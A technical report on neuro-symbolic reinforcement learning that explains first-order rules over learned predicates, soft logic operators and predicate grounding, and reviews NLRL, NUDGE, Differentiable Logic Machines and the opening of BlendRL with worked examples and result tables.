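# First-order rules with learned predicates in neural policies: what logical structure gains and loses

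## Policies, first-order rules and the meaning of predicates

Neuro-symbolic reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train an agent to act and express some or all of its behaviour as logical rules. The agent might steer a character in a video game or move across a grid. Most such agents run on neural networks, which turn an image of the screen into a choice of action through arithmetic that no person can follow. People can read, check and correct a rule such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder and on the same floor". But the agent cannot use this rule until a person or a training process connects "left of" and "on the same floor" to the screen.

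An example from the Atari game Pong shows why people want readable policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) recounts how agents learned to return the ball very well. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that influenced a decision, highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But the agents were inferring the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which is programmed to follow the ball. Hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour lowered the agents' scores. A rule with "the opponent's paddle is above mine" among its conditions would have revealed the shortcut, provided that the condition computed what its wording suggests.

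### Policies and reward

A policy is a function from what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. After every action the environment returns a number, the reward. The return is the total reward over an episode (one complete run of the task), often with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its undiscounted value.

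Training has no labels for the correct action, so it runs the policy many times, estimates which actions led to a better return than expected, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make those actions more probable. Most of the systems discussed below use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes this adjustment in small steps because its objective gives no credit for pushing an action's probability far from its value under the previous policy.

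Reward therefore measures only how well the agent acts. If a policy contains a component labelled "left of" and the agent gets more reward when that component computes something else, training by reward alone will favour the other computation.

### One rule for any number of ladders

In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs ladders between platforms to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, use a rule for this game that looks as follows in slightly simplified notation:

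```
go_right :- left_of(Player, Ladder), same_floor(Player, Ladder).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". `left_of` and `same_floor` are predicates, which are named relations that may or may not hold between given objects. A predicate together with its arguments is an atom. The head of the rule, here an action, comes before the "if", and the atoms after it form the body. The capitalised words are variables, which stand for any object of the right type. The logic is first-order because it has variables over objects. Propositional logic lacks them, so a programmer would need a separate statement for each ladder.

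Replacing the variables with objects, such as `player` and `ladder1`, gives an instantiation of the rule. The head follows if the body is true in any instantiation, so the rule means "go right if there is at least one ladder that you are left of and level with". There is one instantiation per ladder, but the text of the rule stays the same however many ladders there are. Types reduce the number of instantiations. Without them, a scene with 20 objects would have 400 ordered pairs to check, including whether a ladder is left of itself.

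A rule about pixel columns, such as "go right if the player's column is below 80", works as long as the ladder stands at column 80. If the ladder moves to column 30, the rule sends a player at column 50 away from it. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports this kind of failure in a puzzle where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. Decision trees that tested absolute cell coordinates matched relational rules on the grid size used for training, but their return dropped to zero on every other size, while the relational rules stayed above 0.9.

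First-order rules can apply to any number of objects, but the agent that uses them may not be able to handle any number. Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, trained rule-based agents on recordings of a human playing Atari games, and argue that a policy over object relations extends naturally to scenes with more objects. However, their perception network outputs truth values only for a fixed list of atoms. A rule about sharks applies to any number of sharks, but the network can output truth values only for sharks that have entries on the list. Performance also depended on the training scenes. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the rule-based agents scored considerably higher after training on scenes with up to two objects of each type than after training on scenes with one.

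### From the screen to a truth value

First-order rules refer to objects such as ladders, but a screen supplies only pixels. Most of these systems therefore start from an object-centric state, a list of detected objects with attributes such as type and position. BlendRL stores this state as a table with a row for each object and a column for each property, with zeros where a property does not apply (an oxygen gauge has no orientation). A vision model can extract the list from the image. For Atari games, researchers also use OCAtari, a tool built to extract those games' objects. The rules cannot compensate for objects that the detector misses.

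A valuation function then computes the truth of an atom from the objects' attributes, usually as a soft truth value between 0 and 1. In BlendRL, Shindo and colleagues give the example of the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into that range. Suppose the player is at column 58 and the ladder at column 80, and `left_of` is the sigmoid of the ladder's column minus the player's, divided by 10. The difference is 22, so `left_of(player, ladder1)` is the sigmoid of 2.2, or 0.90. If `same_floor` is the sigmoid of (20 − vertical distance) / 10, and the player and ladder are 6 pixels apart vertically, its value is the sigmoid of 1.4, or 0.80.

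An expert can set the constants 10 and 20 by hand, or training can adjust them. A neural network can also replace the whole formula. The predicate's name does not constrain what it computes. Reversing the sign of the column difference leaves the rule's wording, "go right if left of a ladder", unchanged, but the agent now goes right when the ladder is on its left. Concept misalignment is a mismatch between what a learned predicate computes and what its name means.

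Naming a predicate with an ordinary word does not fix its meaning. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAIL* that "left of" needs a different definition in each of three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player must be left of the ladder and on the same platform. In Seaquest, height is irrelevant, and in Skiing, the relation concerns the midpoint between two flags. Their Kangaroo rule omits the `same_floor` atom that the BlendRL rule includes, because `left_of` is supposed to cover the platform. A rule may therefore be shorter only because more of the decision has moved into a predicate, where a reader of the rule cannot see it.

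### Two senses of "grounding"

The literature uses "grounding" in two senses, one of which is connecting symbols to the world. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols in a formal system could have meaning of their own instead of a meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". A computer can manipulate the string `left_of` by its shape alone, and defining it through further strings only raises the same question about those strings. In this sense, grounding a symbol means tying it to something other than symbols.

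To logicians, grounding a rule only means replacing its variables with constants, so `left_of(player, ladder1)` is a "ground atom" whether or not anyone has connected `left_of` to what appears on a screen.

Both senses of "grounding" are in current use. Garrido-Merchán defines a grounding as a substitution of constants for variables, while *sLTN* (2026) uses the word for assigning data and functions to symbols. Prabhakar and colleagues describe grounding as the mapping from pixels to a symbolic representation, but in the same paragraph use "grounded atoms" in the logician's sense. BlendRL grounds rules by removing their variables, whereas GRAIL, from the same research group, grounds concepts by learning what they mean.

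*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), which presents a framework that gives every logical symbol a numerical interpretation, separates the two senses of "grounding" by keeping that word for the link to data and calling the replacement of variables "instantiation". This report follows the same convention from here on, so grounding a predicate means connecting it to observations so that its truth can be computed. Whether a valuation function would satisfy Harnad is a separate philosophical question, since a function that an engineer wrote by hand arguably still gets its meaning from the engineer.

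### Forward reasoning in one step

Forward reasoning starts from the atoms already known and adds every atom that the rules yield. If G is the set of known atoms, one step produces

$$T(G) = G \cup \{A : A \leftarrow B_1, \dots, B_n \text{ is an instantiated rule and } B_1, \dots, B_n \in G\}$$

Suppose a scene has two ladders and G contains `left_of(player, ladder1)`, `same_floor(player, ladder1)` and `left_of(player, ladder2)`. The instantiation for the first ladder has its whole body in G, so the step adds `go_right`. The instantiation for the second adds nothing, because `same_floor(player, ladder2)` is not in G and logic programs usually treat absent facts as false. One step is enough when every body consists of facts about the state and every head is an action. Rules that use other rules' conclusions need repeated steps.

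A step of reasoning can also yield several actions, and logic alone doesn't determine which to choose. Garrido-Merchán orders the rules and takes the action from the first one whose body is true. BlendRL gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities, which requires numbers in place of true and false.

Numeric truth values also help with training, which adjusts parameters along a gradient, according to how much a tiny change in each one would change the result. With strict truth values, a tiny shift in the boundary of "left of" almost always changes nothing and occasionally flips the action, and neither result gives a direction in which to improve.

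### Soft "and", soft "or"

BlendRL computes "and" by multiplication. With `left_of` at 0.9 and `same_floor` at 0.8, the body of the ladder rule has the value 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If each input is 0 or 1, the product agrees with ordinary logic.

For "or", which combines the different instantiations of a rule and the different rules for one action, BlendRL uses a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\text{softor}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \gamma \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(x_i / \gamma)$$

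Here γ is a small positive number that controls the smoothing. Suppose a second ladder stands behind the player and one platform up, with `left_of` at 0.2 and `same_floor` at 0.1, so its instantiation has the value 0.02. With γ at 0.1, combining 0.72 and 0.02 gives 0.7201. The second ladder barely changes the result, as it should, because a distant ladder in the wrong direction should not affect whether the player goes right.

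The result is now smooth in its inputs. Raising `left_of(player, ladder1)` from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the score for going right from 0.72 to about 0.728. If going right turns out well, training can use this gradient to adjust the constants in the valuation function, or the weights of the network that replaced them. Nearly all of the adjustment goes to the first ladder's atoms, because they produced nearly all of the score.

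BlendRL turns scores into a policy with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose the only two actions are going right and climbing, and the rule for climbing yields 0.24. The agent then goes right with probability 0.62 and climbs with probability 0.38. Plain softmax on scores between 0 and 1 cannot make one action more than about 2.7 times as likely as another, so the agent may still often choose a different action when a rule's score is close to 1.

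These operations only approximate logic. Multiplication gives long rules low values, so five conditions at 0.9 each come to 0.59. Stating the same condition twice also lowers the value, from 0.8 to 0.64, although in ordinary logic "A and A" is just A. The smooth maximum is too high when many inputs tie. Thirty ladders at 0.72 each would give 1.06 with γ at 0.1, which is above the maximum truth value of 1, and 0.75 with γ at 0.01.

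Prabhakar and colleagues also multiply for "and" (a t-norm), but for "or" they use the matching t-conorm, which subtracts each input from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts that product from 1. Two ladders at 0.72 then give 1 − 0.28 × 0.28, or 0.92, so moderate reasons combine into a strong one, whereas a maximum would stay close to 0.72.

Researchers interpret soft truth values differently. Prabhakar and colleagues call them probabilities, and Badreddine and colleagues call them the system's degree of confidence. In the ladder example, though, the 0.8 for `same_floor` reflects a vertical distance of 6 pixels and no uncertainty. Multiplying the values would be correct if they were probabilities of independent events, but "left of the ladder" and "on its floor" need not be independent. It is safest to treat soft truth values as scores that behave like logic at 0 and 1.

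### Where the rules come from

An expert can specify the rules. For example, Prabhakar and colleagues wrote predicates and rules by hand for each game, then used training to set the weights on the rules. The alternative is to induce general rules from particular material.

Inductive logic programming is the field that studies this for first-order rules. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe its standard task as having three inputs: background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. The goal is a set of rules which, together with the background knowledge, implies as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. In their illustration, Alice and Bob build lego for a living, Claire and Dave are estate agents, Alice and Claire enjoy lego, and only Alice is happy. A program searching for an explanation can arrive at

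```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

Either condition alone would wrongly classify Bob or Claire as happy. For a policy, the positive examples for `go_right` could be states where a good player went right, and the negative examples states where that player did something else. The space of possible rules is infinite unless someone restricts it, for instance by capping the number of variables or choosing the predicates in advance. These choices require a good deal of human judgement before learning starts.

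Rules for policies can be induced from records of play or reward, from a trained network whose choices the rules should reproduce, or from text that a language model uses to write rules. The third case stretches the meaning of "induction", since a language model can write a rule for a game from a description, without seeing any examples of play. But in all three cases, no expert writes the rules, and someone has to check whether they are any good.

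Combining first-order rules with reward goes back to relational reinforcement learning, which Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens presented in 2001 and which Garrido-Merchán calls the intellectual ancestor of the first-order representation. The 2001 agent learned to stack blocks without knowing in advance what its actions would do. Because it described states, actions and expected returns in terms of relations between blocks, it could ignore the details of a particular goal and reuse earlier results in harder situations. The blocks world supplied facts such as "block a is on block b", which an agent learning from a screen is not given. Shindo and colleagues, the GRAIL team, note in their history of the field that the recent successors of this work, from NLRL in 2019 to BlendRL, still fixed the meaning of their predicates before training.

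### Meaning, fidelity and new layouts

Systems that attach rules to a policy are built so differently that game scores alone are a poor way to compare them. It also helps to compare where their predicates get their meaning, how closely their rules match a trained network, if there is one, and whether they work in layouts they never trained on.

A predicate's meaning may come from an expert's formula, code written by a language model, labelled examples or reward, and each source can introduce different errors. Prabhakar and colleagues trained their perception network on labels derived from OCAtari and then froze it, so each predicate depends on those labels, even where they are wrong, and reward cannot change it later. Training a predicate on reward can fit it to the game, but its name may then no longer describe what it computes. Computing the predicate on many states and comparing the results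 with what a reader would expect from its name can reveal a mismatch.

When someone extracts rules from a trained neural policy, the network is the teacher and the rule-based policy is the student. Fidelity is the share of states in which the student chooses the teacher's action, and it depends on how the states are weighted. If a task has 1,000 states and the student departs from the teacher in ten, fidelity is 99% when all states count equally. If those ten states surround a doorway where the teacher spends a fifth of its time, fidelity weighted by visits is 80%. Garrido-Merchán weights states by the teacher's visits, with later visits discounted, and derives a bound on lost return from the resulting rate of disagreement. When a policy is trained as rules from the start, the rules are the policy, so there is no teacher to match. In BlendRL, a neural network and a set of rules both contribute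 to every choice, so even a perfect reading of the rules explains only part of the behaviour.

A layout is the arrangement and number of objects, walls and cells in an environment, but not its rules. The best reason to test agents on new layouts is that some have looked competent only until something changed. Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, which contains more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, most meant to be easier than the originals. In one, the cars on a motorway stand still. People who had practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. The scores of IMPALA, the most robust of the purely neural agents, fell by more than half in 10 of them.

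Changes of colour barely affected agents with object-centric states, and one type, which decides using trees over object properties, kept its losses under 30% in nine of the 15 games. The performance of all the object-centric agents still fell sharply on most changes to the gameplay. An object list includes the position of the opponent's paddle, so a policy that uses the list can wrongly rely on that paddle, just as a network reading pixels can. Some HackAtari alterations, such as the parked cars, change how the game behaves but not its layout. Another of the 15 alterations, a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man, does change the layout, and human players' scores fell noticeably there too, although by much less than those of the neural agents.

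## NLRL and NUDGE: rules learned by gradient over hand-written predicates

Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning (NLRL, 2019) and NUDGE (2023) are early systems in which an agent learns first-order rules by gradient-based training. A person writes the predicates, and training determines which combinations of them should lead to which action. The later systems BlendRL and GRAIL keep much of this method, but BlendRL has a language model write the rules and predicates, and GRAIL learns from reward what a predicate such as "left of" means. BlendRL also reports Atari scores for NLRL and NUDGE.

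Both systems build on differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP), which Evans and Grefenstette designed to learn rules from labelled examples, without reward (*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, 2017).

### Templates and rule weights

Including a rule in a logic program is a yes-or-no choice, which has no gradient. ∂ILP avoids this choice by generating every rule that fits a template and weighting each rule's contribution to the answer. The template sets how many variables a rule may use beyond those in its head, and whether its body may contain predicates the system is still learning to define. Every body has exactly two atoms, no predicate takes more than two arguments, and no rule may refer to a particular object.

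In one example, the known facts are p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,d), and the system must learn a relation q that holds whenever a chain of p facts leads from one object to another. A template with no extra variables yields 8 candidate rules. A template with one extra variable, which also lets q appear in the body, yields 58. The solution takes one rule from each:

```
q(X, Y) :- p(X, Y).
q(X, Y) :- p(X, Z), q(Z, Y).
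```

∂ILP puts a weight on every pair of candidates, here 8 × 58 = 464 pairs. A softmax turns the weights into proportions that add up to 1, and training raises the proportions of the pairs whose conclusions match the labels. After training, a person reads off the rules whose proportion is above 0.1.

Weighting each rule separately would need only 66 weights. Evans and Grefenstette tried this first, but the smaller model got stuck on harder tasks. It combined two rules for the same predicate by taking the larger result, which discarded the other rule's contribution.

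### One reasoning step in numbers

The system stores a soft truth value for every atom and updates all the values together. Evans and Grefenstette work through an update for this rule, with only two objects, a and b:

```
r(X, Y) :- p(X, Z), q(Z, Y).
```

To compute r(a,b), the system tries both objects as Z. With Z = a, p(a,a) is 1.0 and q(a,b) is 0, so the product is 0. With Z = b, p(a,b) is 0.9 and q(b,b) is 0.8, so the product is 0.72. The rule's result for r(a,b) is the larger product, 0.72.

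Other candidate rules also have r as their head. Suppose the pair containing this rule has a proportion of 0.7, and the remaining pairs give r(a,b) an average value of 0.1. The mixture is then 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.534. The system combines this result, y, with the atom's previous value, x, using the probabilistic sum x + y − xy, the same "or" that Prabhakar and colleagues use. The previous value was 0, so r(a,b) becomes 0.534.

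The system repeats the update T times, because some conclusions depend on others. In the chain example, the first step yields q(c,d), the second q(b,d) and the third q(a,d), so T must be at least 3. But repetition can also raise a value without new support. If p and q stay the same, r(a,b) still rises from 0.534 to 0.783 and then to 0.899.

Every operation between the weights and the final values has a gradient, so training can use an error in a conclusion to adjust the weights of the rules that produced it. Multiplication suits this better than other soft versions of "and". Taking the minimum of two values, for example, sends no gradient to the larger one. On a task of learning "grandparent" from family trees, 96.5% of runs succeeded with multiplication and 61% with the minimum.

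Success also depends on the random initial weights. ∂ILP learned to recognise multiples of 3 in only 10% of 200 runs. Evans and Grefenstette argue that this matters little, because one can keep the run that best fits the training data, and rules that name no specific objects carry over to larger numbers. ∂ILP also performed reasonably with up to 20% of examples mislabelled.

In an early case of concept misalignment, Evans and Grefenstette ran a preliminary experiment in which the system learned which number each image of a handwritten digit stood for while it learned the rules. The task was to recognise when one number is the predecessor of another, and the system mapped each digit n to 9 − n and used the successor relation. Its answers were right, but a reader who assumed that the symbol 3 meant the digit 3 would have misunderstood the rule.

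### From atom values to actions

In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (NLRL), Jiang and Luo (2019) trained rules with reward instead of labels. A hand-written encoder turns the state into atoms, from which the rules derive values for action atoms such as move(a,b). NLRL weights individual rules instead of pairs, which kept memory use below 10 GB in every experiment. It also adds each inference step's conclusions to the original facts rather than to the previous step's values, so repeating a step does not inflate the values.

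If $v_a$ is the value of the atom for action a, σ is the sum of all the action values and |A| is the number of actions, the agent chooses a with probability

$$P(a) = \begin{cases} v_a/\sigma & \text{if } \sigma \ge 1 \\ v_a + (1-\sigma)/|A| & \text{if } \sigma < 1 \end{cases}$$

The second line spreads any missing probability evenly over the actions. If two actions have values 0.02 and 0.0002, dividing each by their sum would give the first a probability of 99%, so the agent would almost always choose it even though the rules barely support it. Under Jiang and Luo's formula the probabilities are 51% and 49%, and the agent can strongly favour one action only by raising the weights of good rules towards 1. Jiang and Luo found this design crucial for learning readable rules that also worked outside the training environment.

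Training uses a plain policy gradient, and a small value network estimates the expected return. The gradient is backpropagated from the chosen action's probability through the reasoning steps to the rule weights, so rules gain weight when they support an action whose return is higher than the estimate.

### Blocks and cliffs

Jiang and Luo tested NLRL on moving blocks and crossing a grid. In the block tasks, the agent has four blocks and a floor, and can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. In UNSTACK it must put every block on the floor, in STACK it must build a single column, and in ON it must put one particular block on another. Its input specifies which block rests on what, which blocks are on top, and which object is the floor. The reward is -0.02 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal, and an episode ends after 50 steps.

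In cliff-walking, the agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 5 × 5 grid and must reach the bottom right corner without stepping on the cliff between them. It is given its coordinates, the smallest and largest coordinate values, and which number follows which. In a windy version, the agent has a 10% chance of moving down regardless of the action it chooses.

The comparison agent was a neural network with two small hidden layers. Jiang and Luo trained both agents from one starting state per task, then changed the starting state or the size without retraining. The table lists selected average returns.

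| Task | Start or size | NLRL | Neural network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK | training | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| | top two blocks swapped | 0.936 | −0.940 | 0.940 |
| | 7 blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| STACK | training | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| | 7 blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| ON | training | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| | 7 blocks | 0.844 | −0.980 | 0.860 |
| Cliff-walking | training | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
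| | top right start | 0.809 | −0.980 | 0.920 |
| | 7 × 7 grid | 0.824 | −1.122 | 0.840 |
| Windy cliff-walking | training | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| | top right start | 0.834 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| | 7 × 7 grid | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

The network did slightly better in training on the four tasks without wind, but failed almost completely when anything changed. An agent that runs out of steps gets a return of −0.98. The rules stayed close to the best possible return in most cases, including with nearly twice as many blocks.

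The comparison favoured the rules because the network always started training from the same four-block column and could succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. In the windy version, the network beat NLRL from all three new starting positions, probably because the wind had pushed it into more of the grid during training. More varied training might therefore have closed much of the gap for new starting states. But the wind did not help on larger grids, where the network still failed and the rules still worked, although less well.

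The agents also received different inputs. In the block tasks, the network received an array of block positions, while the rule-based agent received relations that a person had chosen for the task, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of logical rules from the benefit of good predicates.

### Reading a learned program

NLRL learned the following program for STACK. The number before each rule is its weight.

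```
0.964  pred1(X, Y) :- on(X, Z), top(Y).
0.970  pred2(X)    :- on(X, Y), isFloor(Y).
0.960  pred3(X)    :- on(X, Y), pred1(Y, X).
0.923  pred4(X, Y) :- pred2(X), pred1(Y, X).
0.903  move(X, Y)  :- pred3(Y), pred4(X, Y).
```

Nobody wrote `pred1` to `pred4`. They are invented predicates, which the system defines for itself out of the supplied ones, and a reader has to work out what each means:

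- `pred1(X, Y)` is true if X rests on something and Y is the top of a column. The two conditions have nothing to do with each other, and Jiang and Luo found no meaningful interpretation.
- `pred2(X)` is true if X stands directly on the floor.
- `pred3(X)` is true if X is the top block of a column at least two blocks high.
- `pred4(X, Y)` is true if X stands on the floor with nothing above it and Y is any block.

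The last rule therefore moves a loose block from the floor onto a column of two or more blocks. This is sensible but takes effort to work out, and `pred4` is a roundabout way to pick out a block that is both on the floor and at the top of its column.

Reading the program also reveals a gap, which Jiang and Luo point out. If every block is on the floor, there is no column of two, so no rule applies and the agent moves at random. STACK starts in this state. Of the 25 possible moves, 12 put one block on another, so the agent needs about two tries on average to make its first useful move.

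The weights lower the agent's return a little further. They multiply along the chain of rules, so the value of a correct move is only about 0.72 even when all its conditions hold. When one loose block remains, the agent makes the right move about 73% of the time. Together these two effects would lower the return from 0.940 to about 0.911, and the measured return was 0.910. So a person can predict the agent's return from its program, which would be very hard to do from a network's weights.

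The cliff-walking program has a different flaw:

```
0.990  right   :- current(X, Y), succ(Z, Y).
0.982  up      :- current(X, Y), zero(Y).
0.988  pred(X) :- zero(Y), current(X, Z).
0.561  down    :- pred(X), last(X).
0.411  down    :- current(X, Y), last(X).
0.653  left    :- current(X, Y), succ(X, X).
```

The agent goes up from the bottom row, right whenever it is above the bottom row, and down at the right edge. It never goes left, because the rule for going left requires a number to be its own successor, which is impossible. The rule for going right has no exception for the right edge, so the agent wastes many moves there walking into the wall. From the training start, it needs only one downward move at that edge, so the flaw lowers its return only slightly. From the top right corner, it needs four, and its return was 0.809, while the best possible was 0.920.

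The rules also don't refer to the goal. They work on larger grids because the goal is still in the bottom right corner, but they would lead the agent to that corner even if the goal were elsewhere.

### NUDGE: a trained network narrows the search

Templates become impractical in games with more kinds of objects and relations, because the number of candidate rules grows too fast. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, use a trained neural agent to decide which candidates to keep. Their system, NUDGE (Neurally gUided Differentiable loGic policiEs), also uses no invented predicates, so people named every condition in its rules.

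The search starts from a very general rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy". It generates longer rules by adding one atom at a time, for example "the enemy is close by". It scores each new rule, keeps the best few, extends those, and so on. The score compares the trained network with a policy that has the candidate as its only rule:

$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{1}{N(R)} \sum_{s} \pi_\theta(s)^\top \pi_R(s), \qquad N(R) = \sum_{\tau} \sum_{s} \prod_{j} v_s[j]$$

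Here $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the network's list of action probabilities in state s, and $\pi_R(s)$ is the one-rule policy's list. Their dot product is high when both favour the same action. N(R) measures how often the rule's body is true, using the product of the body's atom values $v_s[j]$ for every instantiation τ and every state. Dividing by N(R) lowers the scores of short rules that are true nearly everywhere.

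For example, take 100 recorded states and two actions, jumping and going right. Every state has an enemy, but the enemy is close in only 20. The network jumps with probability 0.9 when the enemy is close and 0.1 otherwise. The rule "jump if there is an enemy" scores 0.39, and "jump if an enemy is close" scores 2.68, so the search ranks the more specific rule higher.

In the formula as printed, states where a rule does not apply still add to the sum but not to N(R). A rule that applied in only one of the 100 states, where the network happened to jump, would score about 50. The score therefore favours rare rules as well as accurate ones, and the later training of the weights has to separate the accurate rules from those that are merely rare.

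If the network never chose an action in the recorded states, all rules for that action score the same, and the search among them becomes random.

After the search, NUDGE no longer uses the network's choices and learns from reward instead. It has a fixed number of rule slots, each with its own softmax over all the candidates (in one game, 5 slots and 10 candidates). The reasoning uses the product and smooth maximum already described for BlendRL, which inherited them from NUDGE. A neural critic estimates the expected return, as the value network does in NLRL. Agreement with the network therefore guides which rules enter the policy, but the trained policy can choose different actions from the network.

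### Returns on the original and modified games

NLRL had worked with crisp facts such as on(a,b). NUDGE computes soft truth values from object positions, so it can play games with continuous movement. Delfosse and colleagues built three that call for relational reasoning:

- In GetOut, the agent must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy.
- In 3Fishes, it is a fish that must eat a smaller fish and dodge a bigger one.
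- In Loot, it must collect keys and open the chests of matching colours.

All the agents received lists of objects, so the comparison with a neural network is fairer than in NLRL's block tasks. On 3Fishes, NUDGE earned higher returns than a neural agent trained with PPO. It also varied less between runs on GetOut and learned faster on Loot, where it needed 800,000 steps and the neural agent needed 5 million.

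NUDGE's performance depended on both its guided search and its learned weights. Without the search, a policy with 30 rules for 3Fishes and 40 for Loot did worse than NUDGE, whose smallest versions had 6 and 8. On Loot, NUDGE averaged 5.66, but the same rules with every weight fixed at 1 averaged 0.51, about the same as random play.

NUDGE also played two Atari games. It scored 6,259 on Asterix, higher than DQN, an older neural agent, and 21.4 on Freeway, similar to DQN. An expert had supplied the rules for both games, so these scores show only that NUDGE can learn useful weights for those rules.

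Delfosse and colleagues then changed the three games. They retrained the agents only on Loot-Hard, which is harder to learn, so it does not test transfer.

| Game | Change | Random | Neural PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes-C | colour, not size, decides which fish to eat | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| GetOut+ | larger world with five enemies | −22.5 | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| Loot-C | chests in different colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |
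| Loot-Hard | agent must also reach an exit | 1.2 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

GetOut+ is the best evidence that the rules carry over to new layouts. NUDGE used its old rules unchanged in a bigger world with more enemies, while the neural agent did little better than chance. In 3Fishes-C, the agent did not adapt by itself, because a person replaced "is bigger" with "same colour" in the rules before the test. The result still shows something valuable, that someone who understands the change can repair the policy in a minute. On Loot-Hard, the returns varied so much between runs (by 3.2 for the neural agent and 2.0 for NUDGE) that the difference between the two agents is weak evidence of an advantage.

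The gradient that trains NUDGE also shows which input atoms most affected a single decision. In one GetOut state where the agent went right, the important atoms were that it had no key and that the key was to its right. For a neural agent in the same state, the same method gave high importance to the key's horizontal speed and the enemy's vertical speed, which have no obvious connection to which way the agent should go.

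### What the rules cost

People write the predicates that NLRL and NUDGE start with. For GetOut, Delfosse and colleagues supplied predicates for an object's type, for being close, left or right, and for having or not having the key. NUDGE can't learn a relation that is missing from such a list. NLRL can invent predicates, but only by combining those it already has. Even `top` had to be supplied, because NLRL's logic has no negation and so cannot express "nothing is on this block".

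The number of candidate rules grows quickly with the number of predicates. Choosing 3 atoms for a body from 50 possibilities gives 19,600 combinations. NUDGE's search avoids testing them all, but it requires a neural agent already trained to play well.

Memory also grows with the number of objects, since every pair of objects needs a value for every two-place predicate. By Evans and Grefenstette's formulas, the chain example with 4 objects needs up to about 276,000 stored numbers. With 8 objects it needs about 1.8 million, because the largest part grows with the cube of the number of objects. NLRL needs less memory, but it still ran out when *Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested it on sorting lists of 50 elements, finding paths in graphs and a harder version of the blocks world.

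The learned weights also make a policy harder to read than its printed rules suggest. NUDGE's rule for jumping when an enemy is close has a weight of 0.574, and its rule for going left to fetch the key has a weight of 0.315. More than two thirds of the weight in the second rule's slot is therefore on other candidate rules that the printed list omits. Zimmer and colleagues warn that rules extracted from such a mixture may not generalise, because the weight is usually spread over several rules. In the cliff-walking program, the weight for going down is split between two rules that are effectively the same.

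Readable names can also mislead. Delfosse and colleagues added labels such as "to eat" and "to dodge" to the actions in their printed rules. One 3Fishes rule is labeled "up to eat", but its body requires the other fish to be bigger than the agent, which is when the agent should flee. Either the label is wrong or the arguments are in the wrong order, and it is impossible to tell which from the rule alone.

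### Weighting predicates instead of rules

Differentiable Logic Machines, which Zimmer and colleagues designed, avoid the list of candidate rules. Each unit in the network builds a new predicate from two positions, and each position has a softmax over the available predicates. For an "and", the unit computes

$$P_{\text{new}} = \Big(\sum_{P} w_P P\Big) \times \Big(\sum_{P'} w_{P'} P'\Big)$$

Other units do the same for "or", and some negate one of their inputs. Layers of units can build longer formulas. With 50 predicates and three positions, a unit needs 150 weights instead of 19,600. *ANDRE* (2026), a method for learning rules from labelled examples, also needs no templates or candidate rules. It learns whether each predicate should appear in the rule body, appear negated or be left out.

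Zimmer and colleagues also tackled the spread of weight over several options. During training they add random noise to the choices and gradually sharpen each softmax, so that nearly all the weight ends up on one predicate. They then keep only the top choice in each position, which leaves an ordinary logic program with no weights. On family-tree and graph tasks, 95% of runs produced a program that passed every test, compared with 58% when they trained without noise. For the ON task, the simplified program was a single rule:

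```
move(A, B) :- (goalOn(A, B) or isFloor(B)), not on(A, B), top(A).
```

A person can read this at a glance: move a free block to its goal or to the floor, unless it is already there.

This worked less well on difficult tasks. The agents had to train on small problems before larger ones, but once a program had settled on definite choices for a small problem, it could learn little from the next. A version that kept its mixed weights found paths in every test graph. The best readable version, built by stacking several trained networks, succeeded on 72.8% of graphs with 10 nodes and 24.4% of graphs with 50. On the harder blocks world task, Zimmer and colleagues got a good readable policy only by training it to imitate an agent that could already solve the task.

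## BlendRL: rules and predicates written by a language model, tested on altered Atari games

NLRL and NUDGE need a person to write their predicates, and their rules handle split-second reactions poorly. A rule can direct the kangaroo to the next ladder, but dodging a coconut takes timing that is hard to express in a few readable conditions. Shindo and colleagues designed BlendRL to address both problems. A language model, GPT-4o, writes the predicates, the rules and the code that computes each predicate. A neural network that reads pixels also helps choose actions, and a second set of rules controls how much influence the network and the first set of rules have at each moment.

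### From a task description to rules

The translation has three steps: naming predicates, writing rules and writing code. The prompt for the first step contains examples from three simpler games, followed by a description of the new game and its objects. In the Kangaroo description, the player must reach the joey, climb ladders to higher floors, and dodge or attack monkeys that come close. The description also includes directions for walking, which are to go right if the player is left of a ladder and left if the player is right of one. The game's predicates include `left_of`, `right_of`, `on_ladder` and `same_floor`.

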